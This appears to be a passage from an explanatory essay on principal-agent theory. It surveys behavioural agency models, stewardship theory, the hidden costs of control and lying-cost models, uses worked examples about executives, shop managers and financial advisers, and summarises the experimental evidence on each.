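0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 1 = −0.375

She turns it down, although on average it would make her $250,000 richer. The result changes if the board has just granted her options with an exercise price of $30, because she has no accumulated profit to lose on them.

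| Options she holds | If the project succeeds | If it fails | Value to her | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 old ones at $20 | +$1.5m | −$1m | −$0.375m | Decline |
| 250,000 new ones at $30 | +$1.5m | 0 | +$0.75m | Accept |
| 250,000 old and 200,000 new | +$2.7m | −$1m | +$0.225m | Accept |

Ordinary risk aversion could also lead her to decline, but for a different reason. In a common textbook version, a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her total wealth. Such an executive would decline only if everything she owned, including the options, was worth less than $3 million. The loss-averse executive in the first row declines even if she has another $50 million in the bank.

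The example depends heavily on the reference point. If she had been counting on a share price of $36, she would already feel $1.5 million short. The project would then offer an even chance of making up the shortfall or increasing it to $2.5 million. Her average shortfall would fall to $1.25 million, so she would accept. She would also accept if she counted less than about 76 per cent of her options' current value as her own. Wiseman and Gomez-Mejia say only that executives count a portion of this value, so researchers can't be sure what the model predicts unless they know how large that portion is.

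Economists have also put loss aversion into a formal agency model. deMeza and Webb (2003), in *Principal Agent Problems Under Loss Aversion*, showed that the best contract for a loss-averse agent may reward success without penalising failure, whereas pay in the standard model normally rises with performance over the whole range. Their result helps explain why companies grant options at the current share price instead of selling shares to executives at a discount.

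### What the tests found

For *Disentangling Compensation and Employment Risks Using the Behavioral Agency Model* (2007), Larraza-Kintana, Wiseman and colleagues wrote to the chief executives of all 1,184 companies that went public in the United States between 1993 and 1995. Only 108 replied. They rated how risky nine kinds of move would be for their companies, such as buying an unrelated business or laying off staff, and how often their companies made them. They rated research and development the safest of the nine, although many studies use spending on it as a measure of risk-taking.

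As the model predicts, chief executives with more valuable options took fewer risks, and those who felt sure that their jobs had been in danger took more. The evidence is weaker that those who saw a danger of losing pay they needed for living expenses also took fewer risks. This result appeared only after the researchers allowed for other factors, including how much that pay varied. Without those adjustments, the correlation was almost zero (0.01). All these results are correlations, and the link between options and caution may exist because naturally cautious people kept their options for longer.

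Another test, by Devers and colleagues in 2008, pointed the other way. It found that option wealth increased strategic risk, with some differences between kinds of equity pay, as Jain, Zaman and Harjoto (2023) report in *Behavioral Agency Model and Corporate Social Irresponsibility*. Geoffrey Martin, Gomez-Mejia and Wiseman revised the model in 2013 to describe options as a "mixed gamble", in which the executive weighs the wealth she could lose against the wealth she could still gain. The last row of the table above is an example. Their data fitted the revised model, as Chief Executive's *Stock Market’s Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs* explained to a business audience. New options still encouraged risk-taking when executives held valuable old ones, but less strongly.

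The best evidence on whether options cause CEOs to take more risk comes from *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017). An ordinary correlation between options and risk is hard to interpret, because a company that expects to need more risk may grant more options for that reason. Shue and Townsend got round this by using the fact that many boards set option grants in cycles of about two years. Some boards grant options of the same value each year within a cycle, then raise the value when a new one starts. If a company's earlier cycles began in 1990 and 1992, Shue and Townsend predicted an increase in 1994 and checked whether risk rose then.

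They also compared these companies with others that granted the same number of options each year. When share prices in an industry rise, a grant of a fixed number of options becomes more valuable, while a grant of fixed value does not. Both methods gave similar results. A 10 per cent increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8 to 4.2 per cent. The effect was larger where the new options were worth more relative to those the executive already held.

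Caution among executives who hold many options fits the mixed gamble well, but it also fits ordinary risk aversion. Ross showed in 2004 that options encourage a risk-averse manager to take risks by limiting her losses, but also discourage her by tying more of her wealth to the share price. The standard theory therefore doesn't predict that options will generally make managers bolder, though the reformers often write as if it did. An executive who holds many options and remains cautious is not proof of loss aversion.

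Most of the extra volatility came from borrowing. Shue and Townsend found only a modest and generally insignificant effect on investment, so a board that hoped for bolder projects may have mainly got more debt.

The evidence on fairness is less settled. Larraza-Kintana, Gomez-Mejia and Wiseman (2011) returned to the same 108 chief executives in *Compensation Framing and the Risk Taking Behavior of the CEO*. Those who missed their performance targets took more risks, apparently because they feared for their jobs, but pay relative to their peers had no such effect. Jain and colleagues did find an effect of unfair pay, in data on 838 listed American companies from 2001 to 2018. They measured harm to customers, employees and others by official fines and penalties. Companies had more violations when their executives had more to gain from a rising share price, and the link was stronger where the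 executives' pay seemed unfair.

The larger study covers many more companies and a serious outcome. However, it infers executives' sense of injustice from the circumstances of their pay rather than measuring it directly. The smaller study uses executives' own answers, but few responded and the outcome was different. Neither study gives a board much basis for predicting what an underpaid chief executive will do. Researchers have since applied the revised model to new areas. *Mixed Gambles in Product Recalls* (2025), for example, considers how stock options affect the way companies manage their image during a recall.

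### Other ways to motivate an agent

Loss aversion may make executives work harder as well as more cautiously. Zolotoy and colleagues found that American companies were more productive when their chief executives had more option wealth to protect, and that this productivity helped to raise the companies' value. The effect was weaker for executives who were hard to remove. Experiments showing that people try harder to keep money they already have than to earn the same amount support this explanation. Zolotoy and colleagues cite a study in which teachers became more productive when schools paid them in advance and asked for the money back if their students did not improve enough.

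A board may therefore face a trade-off, because an executive who wants to protect a large profit on her options may work hard but also turn down a good project.

In *Behavioral agency theory*, Pepper and Gore (2015) proposed a more general revision. They kept Wiseman and Gomez-Mejia's view of risk and added assumptions about how executives value delayed rewards, how they react to unequal pay, and how money interacts with interest in the work itself. They also moved the focus from monitoring to performance. In their view, shareholders' and executives' interests are most likely to align when executives want to perform as well as they can.

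A gifted and highly motivated chief executive may still put great effort into acquisitions that enlarge her company but make its shareholders poorer.

*Applying economic psychology to the problem of executive compensation* reports that executives discount future rewards very heavily, so deferred pay can cost a company much more than it is worth to them. Suppose a company promises an executive £1 million in three years. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the promise costs the company about £864,000 in today's money. If she discounts the future at 30 per cent a year, it is worth only about £455,000 to her. She would rather have £500,000 now, and the company would save about £364,000 by paying her that instead.

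The article therefore recommends generous salaries and annual cash bonuses, with as few complicated share plans as possible. Executives would have to invest their bonuses in the company's shares until they owned enough to care about its value. This requirement partly undoes the benefit, because they must again wait for their money. It may still be worthwhile if this year's profits hide losses that will appear in three years, a risk not included in the £364,000 saving.

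Reformers also hope that motives other than money can help control opportunism. Cuevas-Rodríguez and colleagues say that these motives may restrain it more strongly than extrinsic rewards "under certain circumstances". Stewardship theorists go further and recommend starting from trust. Some economists argue that payment can weaken a person's other motives. But the shop owner still has to judge how much goodwill her manager has before she cuts his bonus.

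Wiseman, Cuevas-Rodríguez and Gomez-Mejia (2012), in *Towards a social theory of agency*, reject the view that agency theory applies only where egocentric agents try to enrich themselves at the principal's expense. They argue that self-interest, information and methods of control all vary with the institutions around an agency relationship, and that researchers should include those institutions in their models and deduce what follows.

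If the shop manager is the owner's nephew, for example, he may care about her for reasons unrelated to his contract. She will also hear more about his conduct, because his sister works nearby and talks to her every week. But she may find it painful to dismiss him, and he may know it. A theory that only assumed kinder agents would miss this last effect. A theory that included family ties could predict weaker incentives and less shirking in some family firms, and incompetent relatives who stay for decades in others.

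### Do the parts fit together?

Foss complained in 2012 that behavioural agency theory, as Pepper and Gore present it, is a "bouillabaise of very different ingredients". Standard theory may make extreme assumptions, he wrote, but it is consistent. Pepper and Gore do not claim that their additions are consistent with one another, and he thought they should at least have discussed whether they are.

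Different parts of the theory predict different responses from a chief executive who discovers that her rivals earn more. If their pay is her reference point, she feels a loss and takes more risks. If she blames her board, she may do less work. She might also work harder to earn a rise, or, if she loves the job, not react at all. Without a rule for deciding which part of the theory applies, a researcher can explain any of these responses afterwards.

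Foss's objection is much less damaging to the individual reforms. Loss aversion and dislike of unequal pay can both be expressed precisely in mathematics, and deMeza and Webb worked out what loss aversion implies for contracts. Bosse and Phillips deliberately changed only one assumption. Such reforms can be tested and shown to be wrong, which is a point in their favour. A combined theory would need to specify in advance whose pay an executive compares with her own, what she counts as already hers, and which consideration takes priority when they conflict.

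Other critics want to go further. Loizos Heracleous and Luh Luh Lan argued that the social theory of agency leaves deeper premises unchallenged, including the premise that shareholders are the principals. In many legal systems directors owe their duties to the company itself, so better assumptions about executives' psychology would not settle whom they should serve. This is a serious problem for research on large companies, but not for the retired investor and his adviser, who both know the money is the investor's.

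In *Agency theory and social interactions at work*, Lopes (2016) objects to how economists add moral motives to their models. They include fairness or reciprocity as one more term in what a person maximises, which she thinks leaves out what it means to keep a commitment. She notes that organisational scholars, including Pepper and Gore, do not always keep the maximising framework, so her criticism applies mainly to the economists.

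Suppose a supplier offers the shop manager a secret payment to accept a deal that will cost the owner £1,000. If the manager puts half as much weight on her money as on his own, he refuses £400 and accepts £600. An economist could model a more honest manager by assuming that breaking his word bothers him as much as losing £300. He would then refuse £600, but he would still accept £900. Lopes has in mind someone who promised not to take such payments and doesn't work out what the promise is worth each time. Jensen would expect even this manager to accept a large enough payment. To find out who is right about a particular manager, one would have to see whether he kept refusing as the offers grew.

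## The case for trusting agents, and whether control backfires

A manager who refuses every bribe because he gave his word resembles the "steward" of stewardship theory, who identifies with the organisation, takes satisfaction in its success and wants enough freedom to achieve something. Controls designed for a selfish agent are unnecessary for him and may make him worse at his job.

Lex Donaldson and James Davis tested this view in *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory* (1991). In many American companies the chief executive also chairs the board, which is supposed to supervise the chief executive. Agency theory implies that shareholders are safer when someone else chairs the board. Donaldson and Davis argued that shareholders do best when one person holds both posts. Their results did not support the agency prediction and gave some support to their own.

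This is weak evidence about motives, because boards may make chief executives chair as well when they have already done well, whether or not they are stewards. Dan Dalton and colleagues pooled 31 studies in 1998 and found little evidence that combining the two posts systematically affected financial performance.

Stewardship theorists claim only that some managers are stewards. In *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management*, Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson (1997) tried to specify when stewardship is likely. They thought it more likely among people who care about growth and achievement, and in organisations that give employees responsibility instead of supervising them closely. Their steward still maximises utility in Jensen's broad sense, because he gets more of it from serving the organisation than from serving himself.

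### Why mistrust is the safer choice

Davis and his colleagues treated the relationship as a choice that each side makes. The principal can trust the manager or control him, and the manager can act as a steward or pursue his own interests. The table shows the four outcomes, with illustrative payoffs added for a shop owner and her manager.

| | He acts as a steward | He looks after himself |
|---|---|---|
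| She trusts him | Best performance (she gets 10, he gets 10) | He exploits her and she feels betrayed (0 and 8) |
| She controls him | He feels frustrated and betrayed (7 and 3) | Controls limit her losses (6 and 6) |

Both would most like to be in the top left corner, where they get 10 each. But she gets at least 6 if she controls him and may get nothing if she trusts him. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he will act as a steward. Trusting him is then worth 6 to her on average and controlling him is worth 6.6, so she controls him even though she thinks he will probably act as a steward. She does better by trusting him only if she puts that chance above two thirds. He has a similar problem, because he does better as a steward only if he thinks the chance that she will trust him is above 60 per cent. They can easily end up with 6 each.

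This can happen even if neither of them is selfish by nature, because being unsure of each other is enough. Anything that helps them learn about each other, such as a trial period with a small budget, could therefore be worth more than a better bonus scheme.

The bottom left corner is a reminder that principals can also behave badly. Pouryousefi and Frooman, in *The Problem of Unilateralism in Agency Theory*, complain that even writers who use the theory to think about ethics usually discuss only the agent's obligations. In their example, the managers of a shopping mall can't easily check a retailer's finances before he signs a lease, or his upkeep of the shop afterwards. But the retailer depends on the managers to keep the mall attractive, and he can't easily check their plans either. Pouryousefi and Frooman think a norm of reciprocity can restrain both sides, alongside incentives and monitoring.

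### Can distrust create the behaviour it guards against?

Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran made a stronger claim in *Bad for Practice* (1996), an attack on Williamson's use of opportunism. They distinguished opportunistic behaviour from an opportunistic attitude. A camera over the till may stop a cashier from stealing while it is on, but if she resents it, she may become more willing to cheat out of its view. Her employer then discovers more cheating and buys more cameras.

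Monitoring can also prevent an employer from learning whom to trust. In a 1958 experiment by the psychologist Lloyd Strickland, supervisors had to watch one worker more closely than another. Both workers did equally well, but the supervisors later trusted the closely watched one less and kept checking him more. They apparently attributed his good work to the checking.

Ghoshal extended the argument to business schools in 2005, in *Bad Management Theories Are Destroying Good Management Practices*. A mistaken theory about managers, unlike one about planets, may change the managers who learn it. Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton, in *Economics Language and Assumptions* (2005), described three ways this could happen. People who believe the theory design institutions to suit it, as when a shop owner replaces salaries with commission. The staff come to regard chasing commission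 as normal. Describing their work with words such as "incentives" also draws their attention to what they can get out of it.

There is some evidence that language affects how people treat each other. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had people play a game in which each player could cooperate or exploit the other. About two thirds cooperated when the experimenters called it the "Community Game", and about a third did when they called it the "Wall Street Game". The payoffs were the same. The name probably changed what players expected of each other as well as what they wanted. Nobody knows how long such an effect would last in a workplace.

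The evidence about agency theory's influence is more indirect. Evans (2016), in *Agency theory and performance appraisal*, cites Pfeffer's count of articles in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, a leading management journal. In the year before Jensen and Meckling's article, 2.5 per cent cited economics or economists, and by 1993, 40 per cent did. The count shows how far economics had spread among management scholars, but not how it affected anyone's behaviour. Evans blames the theory for part of what goes wrong in annual appraisals, where managers try to help employees develop while also looking for signs of shirking. On this account, employees respond by withdrawing, resisting or gaming the system. This is plausible for some appraisals, but employees would also game a badly designed measure even if their managers had never heard of agency theory.

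*Assumptions about Human Motivation have Consequences for Practice* (Gagné and Hewett, 2024) describes psychologist Edward Deci's experiments of the early 1970s, in which people who had been paid to solve enjoyable puzzles later spent less of their free time on them. Later studies found similar effects from deadlines, surveillance and threats. Gagné and Hewett want employers to help people adopt an organisation's goals as their own, which can work even for dull tasks if people see why the tasks matter. But they also cite research in which management controls increased employees' trust in the organisation, apparently because employees saw the controls as a sign of competence and goodwill.

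Defenders of agency theory can reply to Ghoshal that, like Heath, they use it only as a diagnostic tool. This answers the charge that the theory is too negative about human nature. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the theory is self-fulfilling, because a cashier monitored by a camera sees the camera but not the reasoning behind it.

### A salary for people who dislike lying

Menzies, Hafalir and Simpson (2026) formalize this argument in *The efficiency of moral character*. They point out that a principal who cannot see how hard an agent worked could ask her. The standard theory ignores this possibility because it implicitly assumes that she would lie whenever lying benefited her. Their model gives the agent a "lying cost", the discomfort she feels at saying something false. The standard model is the special case in which this cost is zero.

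Hafalir and Menzies (2023) work through the mathematics in *A Generalized Principal-Agent Model With Lying Costs*. Suppose an agent can work hard or slack. Her project has a 75 per cent chance of success if she works hard and a 25 per cent chance if she slacks. She tells the principal which she did, and he pays her according to her answer and the result, with nothing if she admits to slacking.

The agent dislikes risk, so her satisfaction is the square root of her pay, measured here in thousands of pounds. Hard work costs her 6 units of satisfaction and a lie costs her x. Write a for the square root of her pay after a success and b for the square root of her pay after a failure. She will take the job and work hard if

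0.75a + 0.25b ≥ 6

She also has to prefer working hard to slacking and lying about it:

0.75a + 0.25b − 6 ≥ 0.25a + 0.75b − x

which simplifies to **a − b ≥ 2(6 − x)**. The more she dislikes lying, the smaller the gap the principal needs between her pay for success and her pay for failure. The cheapest contracts that meet both conditions are these:

| Her cost of lying (x) | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Average pay |
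|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £144,000 | £0 | £108,000 |
| 2 | £64,000 | £0 | £48,000 |
| 4 | £49,000 | £9,000 | £39,000 |
| 6 or more | £36,000 | £36,000 | £36,000 |

In the last row, the agent finds lying at least as unpleasant as working. The principal can pay her a flat salary and believe what she tells him, and he gets the same result as if he could watch her. He still has to pay her for her effort, even though she is honest.

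The agent in the first row is much more expensive. Part of the extra pay compensates her for risk. The rest is pure gain to her, because the principal cannot fine her for failure and must reward success heavily instead. An agent therefore profits if the principal thinks her more dishonest than she is. Hafalir and Menzies suggest that managers in the 1980s may have gained this way when companies adopted the standard theory, but leave it to historians to determine whether that was a motive.

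They then suppose that an agent offered an incentive contract infers that the principal does not trust her, and that this makes lying easier for her. The agent with x = 4 needs a gap of 4 between a and b. If every unit of the gap reduces her lying cost by a quarter of a unit, this gap lowers the cost from 4 to 3, so the principal now needs a gap of 6. That lowers her lying cost to 2.5, and he then needs a gap of 7. The gap eventually settles at 8 and her lying cost at 2, and her average pay rises from £39,000 to £48,000. He can't avoid this by making her pay flatter, because she would then slack and lie.

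The spiral follows from the assumption that distrust lowers honesty, and the model does not explain or test that assumption. A bonus is also not always a sign of distrust. Prendergast's company paid its manager in Armenia by results because it let him make the decisions.

Hafalir and Menzies also prove a result that counts against abolishing bonuses. When the principal does not know the agent's lying cost, and it might be lower than the cost of working, a flat salary that induces hard work is never the best contract. A very small bonus adds almost nothing to an honest agent's risk, but it persuades a few agents who would otherwise lie to work. The shop owner who could not tell whether her manager was selfish had a similar reason to keep a small bonus.

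In an article from the University of Technology Sydney, where Hafalir works, Menzies says the model may explain why doctors and lawyers often receive salaries. The standard theory can explain this too. Paying surgeons according to how many patients survive, for example, would give them a reason to turn away the sickest.

### How much people lie

The model matters in practice only if many people are substantially averse to lying. Economists have tested this by asking people to roll a die in private and paying them more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but a large group of honest people will report an average of about 3.5. If everyone reported the number that paid the most, the average would be 6.

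*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people took only about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid a dollar a point, the average report would be about 4.1. People did not lie noticeably more when the stakes rose, though the largest stakes were only about $50.

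This is strong evidence against the assumption that everyone lies whenever it pays and nobody can tell. It is less reassuring to an employer, because an average of a quarter could come from many people who lie a little or from a minority who lie as much as they can.

Abeler and his colleagues concluded from further experiments that people want to be honest and also want others to see them as honest. The second motive may have little effect in the salary model, where every employee says that she worked hard, so a liar does not stand out. Someone who reports rolling a six, by contrast, arouses some suspicion because most rolls are not sixes.

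Hafalir and Menzies and others link incentive pay to misconduct before the 2008 financial crisis, so bankers feature prominently in this debate. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large bank to toss a coin ten times in private, with up to $200 at stake. Employees who had first answered questions about their leisure reported winning 51.6 per cent of tosses, close to the 50 per cent expected from honest reporting, while those first asked about their jobs reported winning 58.2 per cent. The result suggested that a business culture can weaken honesty, but Zoe Rahwan and colleagues did not find the same effect when they tested bankers in other countries in 2019.

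### The hidden costs of control

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested whether control itself reduces effort. An agent started with 120 points, worth real money, and decided how many to give up. The principal started with nothing and received two points for each one she gave up. Before she decided, he could leave her free to choose any amount or impose a minimum. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group.

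A selfish agent gives exactly the minimum if the principal sets one and nothing otherwise, so a principal who expects selfishness should always set one. Each agent said what she would give in both cases before learning what her principal had chosen.

| Minimum available | Average given under control | Average given when free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 26.7 |

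With a minimum of 10, principals who imposed it earned 35 points on average, and those who did not earned 46. The minimum forced selfish agents to give more, but most of the others gave less, and many of them said they took it as a sign of distrust. About 70 per cent of principals in this group chose not to impose it. A minimum of 20 caused almost no net loss, because the extra points from selfish agents made up for most of what the others withheld.

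Agents gave considerably more when the experimenters set the minimum at 10 than when their own principal did. So they minded the principal's decision to impose the minimum more than the minimum itself. This fits Bosse and Phillips's idea that people stop cooperating with those who treat them unfairly, though here the principal had only protected himself against getting less than 20 points.

The result has held up only in part. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an index of replications, lists one replication and classes its outcome as mixed. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) ran the groups with minimums of 5 and 10 four more times, with 476 people. They also found that many agents gave less under control, but the loss was usually too small to cancel what principals gained from the selfish agents. Nobody seems to have done a meta-analysis of the experiments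 on this question.

Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer later compared agents in a laboratory with agents on the internet. Both groups rewarded principals who chose not to control them, but the reward was smaller online and control worked better there. Principals earned the most by choosing the highest level of control, and many did so. Staff who work from home and rarely meet their manager may be more like the online group.

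Freedom from control can still be a useful gift. In *A Real-Effort Experiment on Gift Exchange with Temptation* (2015), workers could waste time on the internet while doing a task. The temptation made them less likely to repay a generous wage with hard work. But when a manager could have blocked the internet and chose not to, workers put in high effort. The manager's choice seems to have mattered more than the internet access, which implies that a firm that never considered blocking the internet would not get this benefit.

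Incentives can also reduce goodwill simply because principals who use them offer lower wages. *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* reports experiments in which principals could offer a wage with or without explicit incentives. Voluntary effort fell when there were incentives, mostly because of the lower wages. Agents were about as willing to repay a given wage with effort as they were without incentives. An employer who adds a bonus without cutting salaries might therefore avoid much of the damage.

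### Does studying economics make people selfish?

If theories of selfishness are self-fulfilling, people who study them should become more selfish. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) found some support for this in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do, about 60 per cent of economics students betrayed their partners, compared with about 39 per cent of other students. Frank and his colleagues also asked students at the start and end of a term whether they would return a lost envelope of money. Students whose economics lecturer specialised in game theory became more cynical over the term than students taking astronomy.

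The first comparison can't separate the effect of the course from differences in who chooses it. The second is better, but it relies on what students said about imaginary situations.

Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) studied real decisions at the University of Zurich, where students choose every semester whether to contribute to two funds for other students. Business students were already less generous than others in their first semester, before attending any lectures, and their studies did not widen the gap. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) used similar data from the University of Washington and also concluded that less generous people chose to specialise in economics. However, students of other subjects gave less after taking an economics course, so training may affect people who do not choose to specialise in economics.

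A later study by Daniele Girardi, Samuel Bowles and colleagues followed students through four intermediate microeconomics courses with different content and compared them with students on other courses. None of the four had a discernible effect on how selfishly students behaved in experiments or how selfish they thought other people were.

These studies support selection more than indoctrination. They also show that the standard version of Ghoshal's argument, that teaching students the theory makes them more selfish, is weak. But they do not test the version that matters most to employees, who may never have studied economics and encounter the theory only through the targets and checks imposed on them. A business school might also change the schemes its graduates design without changing how generous the graduates are.

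### When a dishonest minority is enough

Standard theorists have a good reply to most of this evidence. Even if only a few people are opportunistic, a principal who cannot identify them in advance may need safeguards against everyone. *Screening Ethics when Honest Agents Care about Fairness* supports this with a model in which some agents are honest only if they consider the contract fair. In that model, when dishonesty is likely enough, the principal's best contract is the one he would offer an agent he knew was dishonest.

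The share of selfish agents needed to justify control depends on how much selfish behaviour the control prevents and how much goodwill it destroys. Suppose that a minimum of 10 points in Falk and Kosfeld's game makes each selfish agent give 10 points instead of nothing, and makes every other agent give 13 points less. Control then benefits the principal only if more than 57 per cent of agents are selfish. If the other agents give only 5 points less, the threshold falls to a third.

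Theft is different. If one financial adviser in 500 would steal a client's entire savings of £200,000, the average loss is £400 per client. An audit that prevented the theft for £100 per client would be worthwhile unless it also cost the client more than £300 in lost goodwill. That seems unlikely, because few honest advisers would work less hard after someone checked their clients' accounts.

The laboratory games leave out this sort of danger, since the worst an agent can do is give nothing. Their participants are also usually strangers who never meet again, and the "work" often consists of handing over money. In a company career, the hope of promotion and the fear of dismissal restrain selfish people without any special controls. Resentment can also build up over years, or employees can get used to a rule that annoyed them at first. The games show that some people will do less for their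 principal because he distrusts them, but they don't measure the size of that effect in a company.

In a field experiment by Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), a telephone fundraising company paid its callers partly for the donations they said they had secured, and rang some donors back to check. It secretly varied how many false claims it appeared to detect. A substantial number of callers made more false claims when they seemed less likely to be caught, as the standard theory predicts. Many others did not, and false claims rose less among callers who thought well of their employer. The company needed some checks, but treating its staff well made those checks less important.

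Trust and control can even strengthen each other. In experiments by Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026), trust did little good when contracts were hard to enforce, because cheating remained too attractive, and better enforcement did little good when people started out distrustful. The gains were largest when both trust and enforcement were high. With some protection against being cheated, a trusting person can risk making a generous offer and find out who reciprocates.

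How a principal introduces a control may matter as much as the control itself. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic (2011) found that the hidden costs disappeared when a minimum did not single out one agent, or when it only stopped the agent from taking what already belonged to the principal. A shop owner who counts every till each evening, including her own, is therefore less likely to offend her cashiers than one who starts counting only the new cashier's.

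## The case for honest incompetence

A shop owner has good reason to count the tills every evening even if nobody steals, because honest cashiers sometimes give the wrong change. Hendry built an account of agency on problems like this. In his 2002 article, he argued that most of the familiar problems of delegation would remain even if every agent were honest, and that delegation itself may cause effects commonly blamed on self-seeking.

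Most of the writers who want agency theory to allow for more varied motives, or more trust, still assume that the agent can do the job if she wants to. Hendry doubts that she always can. According to Karjalainen's *Challenges of Purchasing Centralization* (2009), Hendry replaces the assumption of complete competence with Simon's bounded rationality. The same limits apply to the principal, who cannot say unambiguously in advance what he will want in every situation.

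### An honest adviser and a vague client

Suppose the retired client tells his adviser that he wants his savings to be "safe". He may mean that they should never fall by much in any year, which would favour cash and bonds. Or he may mean that they should last until he is ninety-five, which may require many shares, because inflation reduces what cash will buy. He may not have noticed that these are different aims.

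He could try to write down what he would want in every circumstance. But if ten yes-or-no facts matter, such as whether he falls ill or his daughter gets divorced, the list needs 1,024 entries. He also has no experience of most of those situations, so he can only guess how he would feel in them.

Linder, Foss and Stea (2014), in *Epistemics at Work*, credit Hendry with pointing out that standard agency theory assumes this problem away. The standard models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take and can therefore work out which one he prefers. They leave out the common case in which someone hires an expert because he does not know what needs doing.

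Linder and his colleagues add that real principals seldom know how much their agents dislike risk, although the standard contract depends on it. In the linear model, the shop owner offered her manager a third of the takings because she thought his aversion to risk, r, was 2. If it is really 6, the best share is 1/7, which would produce a surplus of 0.07, whereas a share of 1/3 produces −0.06. If the manager also misjudges how badly he will take a poor month, he will accept the contract and they will both regret it.

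Hendry points out that agents make mistakes even in simple tasks, and make more when a task needs judgement or other people's cooperation. Extra effort does not guarantee success, so an adviser who understands her client perfectly may still choose the wrong portfolio for him.

A small calculation shows what the two kinds of error cost. Suppose the client would do best with half his savings in shares, and that he loses £1 a year for every squared percentage point by which his portfolio misses this mark. Holding 60 per cent in shares then costs him £100 a year, and holding 30 per cent costs him £400. His vague instructions give the adviser a target that is wrong by 20 points (the standard deviation), and her own technical mistakes have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the two are unrelated and neither leans one way, his average loss is

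20² + 15² = 400 + 225 = **£625 a year**

This is a residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's sense, although nobody has been selfish.

### Why checks and bonuses remain

The client also has a reason to pay for monitoring. If an accountant charges £100 a year and catches enough technical mistakes to halve their standard deviation, the £225 falls to about £56, and the client is £69 better off. The adviser might also willingly buy negligence insurance, which suits an honest adviser better than a dishonest one because insurers usually refuse to pay for deliberate fraud.

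How the principal pays the agent also matters. Hendry notes that a boundedly rational agent may be unable to tell which of two courses would serve the principal better, and may then take the one that pays her more without being dishonest or neglecting her duty.

Suppose an adviser has to choose between two funds for each of 100 clients. In 70 cases she can tell which fund is better and recommends it, and in 35 of these, that fund also pays her the higher commission. In the other 30 cases she can't tell, so she recommends the one with the higher commission. She therefore recommends the higher-commission fund to 65 clients. A researcher who saw only these totals would correctly conclude that commission affects her advice, but might wrongly conclude that she puts her income before her clients. The clients still have good reason to want both funds to pay her the same commission.

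This defence works only where the adviser really can't tell which fund is better. If the funds are identical except that one has higher charges, an honest adviser will recommend the cheaper one.

An honest agent can also learn from a bonus what the principal wants. If the shop owner has asked her manager only to "look after the shop", he may not know whether to cut prices to attract customers or keep them up to protect profits. If she ties a bonus to profit, he knows that profit is what she cares about. The bonus could be very small, since he needs the information and not the money. The selfish manager of the linear model, by contrast, works thirty times as hard for a 30 per cent share as for a 1 per cent share. But if the owner ties the bonus to a measure that doesn't reflect what she wants, an honest manager will pursue the wrong goal in good faith.

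Hendry does not say in his abstract which one prediction separates his theory from the standard one. The two theories are more clearly alike on costs and checks than on bonuses. In the linear model, a manager who values the owner's money as much as his own gives full effort without a bonus. There are still reasons to tie honest agents' pay to outcomes, but they don't require putting much of the agents' income at risk.

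### Errors that go either way

Hendry also suggested why agency theorists had paid so little attention to incompetence. Once a modeller knows what the principal and the agent each want, she can work out which way self-interest will push the agent. A cashier who steals, for example, leaves the till short. Incompetence could push the agent in any direction, so an honest cashier who miscounts may leave the till short on some evenings and over on others.

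That explains only part of the neglect. The £625 figure did not depend on knowing whether the adviser would hold too many shares or too few. A modeller needs only the typical size of the errors. Some economists have modelled organisations whose members are honest but fallible.

Incentives can achieve less when the client doesn't know in which direction an adviser will err. If a selfish adviser always holds 10 points too much in shares because they earn her commission, the client can change her pay so that she holds less. But an honest adviser holds too much about as often as too little, so a payment that lowered her choice by 10 points every time would add £100 a year to the client's average loss.

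However, honest errors do sometimes favour one side. Suppose a cashier gives £5 too much change ten times a month and £5 too little ten times. Customers point out eight of the times they got too little, but only two of the times they got too much. She corrects those mistakes, and the till ends the month £30 short, which looks to the owner like petty theft.

Hendry accepts that competent self-seeking and honest incompetence are hard to tell apart without specific knowledge of the people involved. This difficulty matters because the two call for different remedies.

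### Guidance and training

Hendry's two remedies correspond to the two sources of error. Training improves the agent's technical skill. Guidance helps her understand the principal's aims beyond what the contract states, including his values, his circumstances and what he would give up first. Hendry recommends guidance as an alternative to a detailed contract when objectives are complex, depend on values or vary with context.

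In the calculation above, guidance reduces the £400 from misunderstanding, and training reduces the £225 from technical mistakes. Suppose a long conversation costs the client £150 in fees and halves the standard deviation of the misunderstanding. The £400 falls to £100, so he gains £150 overall. The adviser could use the time to show him that a fall of a fifth means losing £40,000 and ask what he would do the next morning, since he may not know what he wants until he answers.

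A bonus for good results would do little to correct the misunderstanding, because the adviser is already trying to give him what she thinks he wants. At best it might encourage her to ask more questions.

Training benefits all the adviser's clients at once. If a £2,000 course halved the standard deviation of her technical mistakes, it would save each client about £169 a year, so no single client would pay for it. But her hundred clients would together save nearly £17,000 a year, so she or her firm could recover the cost through slightly higher fees. Guidance can't be shared in this way, because knowing what one client means by "safe" helps her little with the next.

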